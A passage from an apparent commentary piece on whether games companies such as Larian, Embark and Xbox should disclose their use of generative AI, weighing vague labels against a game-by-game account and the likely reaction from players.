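Many of Larian's critics, for example, would not have objected to an artist searching Google for pictures of castles. When they heard "concept art" and "AI", they assumed a machine was doing the artist's job, which Vincke said was not happening. If most studios do something similar, punishing the one that mentions it doesn't help artists and teaches other studios to keep quiet.

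This is a strong argument against using a single label for every use, and against requiring studios to declare research, emails and bug fixes. It is a much weaker argument against telling players what AI made in the finished game. A studio can write that it generated the ping voices with the actors' consent and used AI for nothing else that players see or hear. Some buyers will still overreact, but they will know how the studio used AI. The better rule is probably close to Steam's current one, with the use named beside the label and some explanation of whose work trained the model.

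### What would happen to a company that took Stirrup's advice

A games company that announced "We're using AI" could expect enthusiasts to react loudly and casual players to care much less. It could also expect to lose some sales, though the loss would be hard to see in a popular game. *ARC Raiders* is the main reason to think that a very good game can survive the anger. A game that sells on its writing or art would be at greater risk, because players most dislike the use of AI for those. An unknown game would also be at greater risk, because buyers have little more than the store page to judge it by.

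Stirrup's "We're using AI" is vague enough to cover every studio that Xbox owns, which would add to the damage. Because somebody at head office uses a chatbot, a *Diablo* player might suspect that AI made the monsters, and a *Halo* player might suspect the same of the music. Xbox would then face the penalty for AI art even on games that contain none.

A game-by-game account of AI use would do a company less harm and tell players more. Larian's January answers come closest to one, but the studio gave up one use of AI at the same time, so it is impossible to say whether the detail or the concession did more to calm its fans. Diego Baca's experience with Windows shows that a specific, polite statement can still attract insults. Employees would also benefit, because those who use AI for uncontroversial work could say so without seeming to admit to the disputed uses.

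Stirrup was probably too optimistic about how quickly people would move on. Embark was still answering questions about its AI voices a year after the game came out. Honesty would also hurt Xbox while rivals that kept quiet appeared to use less AI than they did. Xbox would risk less by being honest if every publisher had to answer the same questions about its finished games.
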